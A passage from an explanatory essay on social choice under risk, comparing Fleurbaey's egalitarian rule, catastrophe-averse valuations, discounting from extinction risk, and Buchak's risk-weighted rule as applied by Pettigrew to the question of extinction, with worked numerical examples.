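If both people have 1, the equivalent is 1. If one has 1 and the other has 0, it is (1/2)² = 0.25, below their average utility of 0.5.

Someone averse to catastrophe can instead apply a concave function, which rises more slowly at higher values, to total utility. With a square root, raising the total from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the value of an outcome, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.41. This makes it especially important to avoid the outcome where everyone loses.

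| | Shared fate | Opposite fates | No coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, expected value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, expected value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Square root of total utility, expected value | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks shared fate first because a shared fate never leaves one person worse off than the other, while the catastrophe-averse rule ranks it last because it might leave nobody with a good life. Neither rule supports Diamond's preference for opposite fates over no coin, since both depend only on final distributions.

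The disagreement is the same with more people. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die, and we must choose between a 1% chance that all of them die and the certain death of one. The equally distributed equivalent has an expected value of 0.99 with the shared risk and 0.98 with the certain death, so Fleurbaey's rule ranks the shared risk higher. The expected square root of total utility is 9.90 with the shared risk and about 9.95 with the certain death, so a catastrophe-averse person would accept the certain death.

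Both rules violate the ex ante Pareto principle, which treats shared fate and opposite fates as equally good. Raising the prize in the gambles leads to a more serious conflict. In the next table, the prize is 1.2, and the alternative is a safe policy that gives each person 0.5.

| | Expected utility for each person | Expected equally distributed equivalent | Expected square root of total |
|---|---|---|---|
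| Safe policy: both have 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared gamble: both have 1.2 or both have 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Opposite gamble: one has 1.2 and the other 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.10 |

Each gamble is better than the safe policy for both Ana and Ben, but Fleurbaey's rule rejects the opposite gamble and the catastrophe-averse rule rejects the shared one.

### When to override what everyone prefers

Fleurbaey justifies overriding unanimity about the opposite gamble by pointing out that Ana and Ben both want it only because neither knows who will lose. Anyone evaluating the policy already knows the final distribution, in which one person will have 1.2 and the other nothing. Once the coin lands, the loser will wish society had chosen the safe policy. In a 2013 paper, Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued that if we know we would favour an option whatever we learned, we should choose it now. Someone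 who cares about equality would favour the safe policy whether the coin landed heads or tails, so they should choose it before the toss.

This argument does not apply to the shared gamble, where Ana and Ben win or lose together. Fleurbaey therefore keeps the Pareto principle for risks that create no inequality. He also requires that one policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. These two principles lead to his rule. We can replace each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility, without changing how good the policy is. We can then rank policies by the expected utility that any one person would have after this replacement.

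*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2021) applies the same approach to cases where people's existence and preferences are uncertain. It proves that no ranking can meet minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's ex ante preferences. One way to avoid this result is to give up the ex ante Pareto principle, which again allows rules based on equally distributed equivalents.

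The drawback of Fleurbaey's approach is clearest when inequality results from a small risk that everyone would willingly take. Suppose one treatment leaves each of 100 patients with a utility of 0.985, while another gives 99 of them a utility of 1 and kills one, whom nobody can identify in advance. Each patient's expected utility is 0.99 with the second treatment, so all of them would choose it. But the second treatment's equally distributed equivalent is only 0.98, so the rule recommends the first. The patient who dies would have reason to regret the second treatment, but the other 99 would regret the first. Thomas objected to egalitarians that it is strange to protect people from inequality by giving every one of them worse prospects.

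A catastrophe-averse person has even more trouble justifying an override. Nothing anyone could learn about the coin would set Ana's interests against Ben's in the shared gamble. If they both think the gamble is worth it, there is no victim on whose behalf to refuse it. Someone could say that having a survivor matters for its own sake, perhaps to remember the dead or continue what they were doing. But if the reason is that the survivors will have descendants, a total already counts those descendants separately.

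### Discounting without impatience

In *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, Bommier and Zuber (2008) derive a discount on later generations from aversion to catastrophe and a risk of extinction, without any pure time preference.

Suppose there is one person in each of two generations, and each has a utility of 1 if they exist. The value of a history is the square root of its total utility. If both people are certain to exist, an extra bit of utility has the same value whether the earlier or the later person gets it, because it adds the same amount to the total.

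Suppose the second person has only a one-half chance of existing. A small gain for the first person is worth 1/(2√1) = 0.5 per unit in the short history and 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354 in the long one, for an average of about 0.427. A gain for the second person is worth about 0.354 per unit in the long history and nothing in the short one, for an average of about 0.177. The second person's weight is therefore about 41% of the first person's, whereas extinction discounting alone would make it 50%. The first person gets extra weight because they also exist in the short history, where total utility is lower and a gain matters more.

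The effect is easier to follow over many years if the value of a history is 1 − exp(−kS), where S is its total utility and k measures aversion to catastrophe. With a constant hazard h and a utility of u in each year, the weight on later years falls at a rate of about

h + ku

per year. If h is 0.1% and ku is 0.4%, people's utility counts for 61% as much a century from now as it does today, compared with 90% under extinction discounting.

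A pure time preference of 0.4% would produce the same weights but place a lower value on preventing extinction. With the exponential function, surviving this year instead of dying out adds about ku/(h + ku) to the value of the history, and each extra unit of utility this year adds about kh/(h + ku). Survival is therefore worth u/h units of this year's utility, or 1,000 years at the current level of utility, the same as without catastrophe aversion. With a pure time preference of 0.4%, it would be worth only 200 years.

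So we cannot infer from how a society discounts ordinary benefits how much it should pay to survive. Using a model of growth and pollution, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015) similarly find in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* that either pure time preference or aversion to risk over the whole future can account for the same economy, as long as pollution cannot cause a collapse. If a collapse is possible, the choice between them greatly affects how much pollution to prevent, according to Méjean's *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*.

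This way of discounting has a different ethical basis from impatience, since it treats two people alike if they are equally certain to exist. But it still violates the ex ante Pareto principle, and it gives people in the far future less weight than their chance of existing would justify.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

All the rules so far use expected values, even if not of total utility, but Lara Buchak's rule does not. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak applies it to the original position to argue that the interests of the relatively worse off matter more.

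Suppose a prospect has possible utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, in order from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Its risk-weighted value is

V = u₁ + R(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + R(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The chooser starts with the worst possible utility and adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function R describes the chooser's attitude to risk and rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If R(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement has a weight of only a quarter, so the chooser is averse to risk.

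The philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates the rule with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but squaring probabilities makes it worth only 25. Expected utility theory could explain her preference for the first reserve only if each extra species were worth less to her than the last, but she values them all equally.

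Behind the veil, Buchak's rule still assigns the same value to shared fate, opposite fates and no coin. Each gives the chooser a one-half chance of 1 and otherwise 0, so with R(p) = p² each is worth 0.25. The indifference to shared risk comes from the veil, which combines the chance of being a particular person with the chance of a particular outcome, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

### Pettigrew's challenge

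Buchak's rule can count against preventing extinction if we apply it to the total utility of the future instead of one person's prospects. Pettigrew (2022) raises this challenge in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Longtermists, who think the most urgent priority is to protect and improve the far future, usually assume that we should maximise expected utility. Pettigrew grants their view of what makes a future good but questions this assumption about risk.

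A simplified version has three possible futures: a miserable one worth −100, extinction worth 0 and a happy one worth 100. Donating to a charity that reduces extinction risk changes their probabilities as follows:

| | Miserable future (−100) | Extinction (0) | Happy future (100) | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value, R(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No donation | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 20 | −10 |
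| Donation | 0.104 | 0.590 | 0.306 | 20.2 | −10.4 |

Without the donation, there is a 0.9 chance of avoiding misery and a 0.3 chance of a happy future, so the risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = −100 + 81 + 9 = −10.

With the donation, it is

−100 + 0.896² × 100 + 0.306² × 100 ≈ −100 + 80.3 + 9.4 ≈ −10.4.

The donation raises the probability of the happy future by 0.006 and that of the miserable one by 0.004, but the second change has more weight because, at these probabilities, squaring makes a small change in the chance of avoiding misery count three times as much as the same change in the chance of a happy future. Certain extinction would have a risk-weighted value of 0, higher than either −10 or −10.4.

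This chooser is averse to catastrophe in the sense that they would rank opposite fates above shared fate if they applied the rule to total utility. But the catastrophe they most want to avoid is a future full of misery, which extinction would prevent.

Pettigrew's own model has much smaller probabilities. Its best future is happy and its worst is miserable, and in both, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The probability of the happy future is one in 100,000, that of the miserable future is one in 10 million, and that of extinction within a century is 1%. If R(p) is p raised to the power of 1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million and the miserable future's weight rises to about 15 in 100 million, so the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one despite being a hundred times less likely.

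Pettigrew argues that when our decisions could harm others, we should take their attitudes to risk into account and give extra weight to those of the more cautious. He imagines eight mountaineers roped together. Five would accept the risk of going on, three would prefer to turn back, and the leader has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back. Since most people seem to be averse to risk, even a donor who is not might have to choose cautiously for future people.

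He does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. He says he does not know what conclusion to draw. He expects many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject longtermists' ethical assumptions, and he hopes it will make people think harder about risk.

### How much depends on the numbers

The result in the simplified example depends on how the donation divides the 0.01 of probability it takes from extinction between the happy and miserable futures. If they gained in proportion to their original probabilities, they would rise to 0.3075 and 0.1025, and the risk-weighted value would rise very slightly, to −9.99. The donation makes things worse on this rule only if more than about a quarter of the 0.01 goes to the miserable future. Pettigrew justifies an unequal division in an earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), by arguing that efforts to secure a happy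 future may make the future long without making it happy. For instance, research on dangerous viruses could help people prevent pandemics or help someone hold the world to ransom.

Another reply is that a happy future contains goods with no equally bad counterpart in a miserable one, such as great art and scientific discoveries. If these made the happy future worth more than about 198 instead of 100, donating would be better than not donating under the risk-weighted rule. The value required can rise sharply with a small increase in risk aversion. In Pettigrew's larger model, the happy future would have to be worth 2.5 times as much if R(p) = p^1.5, and eight times as much if R(p) = p^1.6.

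A cautious donor could also try to improve the future. Moving 0.001 of probability from the miserable future to the happy one, without changing the risk of extinction, raises the risk-weighted value by 0.24 and expected utility by 0.20. So if donors can find ways to prevent lasting misery, risk aversion is a stronger reason to do that than to bring about extinction. Pettigrew accepts that mixed efforts of this kind can reverse his ranking, but finds that they must emphasize quality much more as the chooser becomes more cautious.

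Buchak herself reached a different conclusion in a 2019 lecture, which Pettigrew describes in a footnote. On her view, morality requires us to avert extinction rather than improve the health of people alive today, but we should improve their health rather than raise the chance of a wonderful future. Her rule gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, so it favours preventing extinction when extinction is the worst thing that could happen. It counts against prevention only when a future worse than extinction is sufficiently likely.

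### Risk-weighting and the people at risk

Another objection is that applying Buchak's rule to total utility can override what everyone prefers. Pettigrew considers a case where Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is averse to it. Both prefer the first of two policies, but the second gives higher total utility whatever happens. He replies that any plausible rule for total utility would choose the second, and that the conflict arises because Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk.

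But the conflict can also arise when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Suppose Ana and Ben both square probabilities. They can each have 0.5 for certain, or they can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 1.5 and which gets 0. The gamble is worth 1.5/4 = 0.375 to each of them, so both prefer the safe policy. But the gamble gives a total of 1.5 for certain and the safe policy only 1, so someone who applies the rule to total utility would choose the gamble.

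*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) examines whether the veil can remove such conflicts. In the following examples, a fair coin decides between two outcomes for Cat and Dan, who both square probabilities. The same rule determines the value of a distribution behind the veil, because an equal chance of being each person is also a risk. For instance, a distribution of 46 and 10 is worth 10 + 36/4 = 19.

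| | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | Value of distribution, heads and tails | Value of prospect, Cat and Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 20, 20 | 50, 10 | 20, 20 | 27.5, 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Policy E | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 12.5, 27.5 | 20, 20 | 17.5 |
| Policy F | 46, 10 | 10, 46 | 19, 19 | 19, 19 | 19 |

Someone behind the veil prefers policy F to policies C and E. Preferring F to C goes against the chooser's own judgement of outcomes, because C leads to a better distribution whichever way the coin lands. E gives both Cat and Dan better prospects than F, so preferring F to E goes against everyone's preferences.

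Nebel also considers applying the rule in two stages. If we first find the value of each distribution and then adjust for the risk of the coin toss, we can favour a policy that is worse for everyone. If we first find the value of each person's prospects and then adjust for inequality between them, we can choose a policy that is certain to lead to a worse distribution. The single-stage version, which Buchak's chooser would use, has both problems. Nebel thinks this undermines Buchak's argument, because Buchak wants to be able to justify decisions to each person affected.

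These are good reasons to doubt that Buchak's rule is right for society in general, but they do not completely answer Pettigrew's challenge. Suppose the same possible people would live in the happy future and in the miserable one. Each of them has a 0.3 chance of a happy life, a 0.1 chance of a miserable one and a 0.6 chance of never existing. If they all square probabilities and non-existence is worth 0, the donation makes this prospect worse for each of them. In this case the ex ante Pareto principle supports Pettigrew's conclusion, because all these people share the same fate.

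Defenders of the equal-chance objective can avoid that conclusion while keeping these values only if they insist that prospects for an individual satisfy independence, as expected utility theory requires. They can argue for this from the link that McCarthy and colleagues proved between independence and the strong Pareto principle. The policies for Cat and Dan illustrate this argument.

Even expected utility theory does not guarantee that preventing extinction is better. Utilities are derived from choices between lotteries, so the utility of a terrible life already reflects the chooser's caution about it. If the chooser would rather not exist than have an even chance of the happy life or the miserable one, misery must be worth less than −100. The donation in the example lowers expected utility if misery is worth less than −150, and certain extinction is better than the original gamble if misery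 is worth less than −300. Pettigrew notes that some people think pain can be worse than pleasure can be good. Someone who agrees could share his worry about long futures without accepting Buchak's rule.
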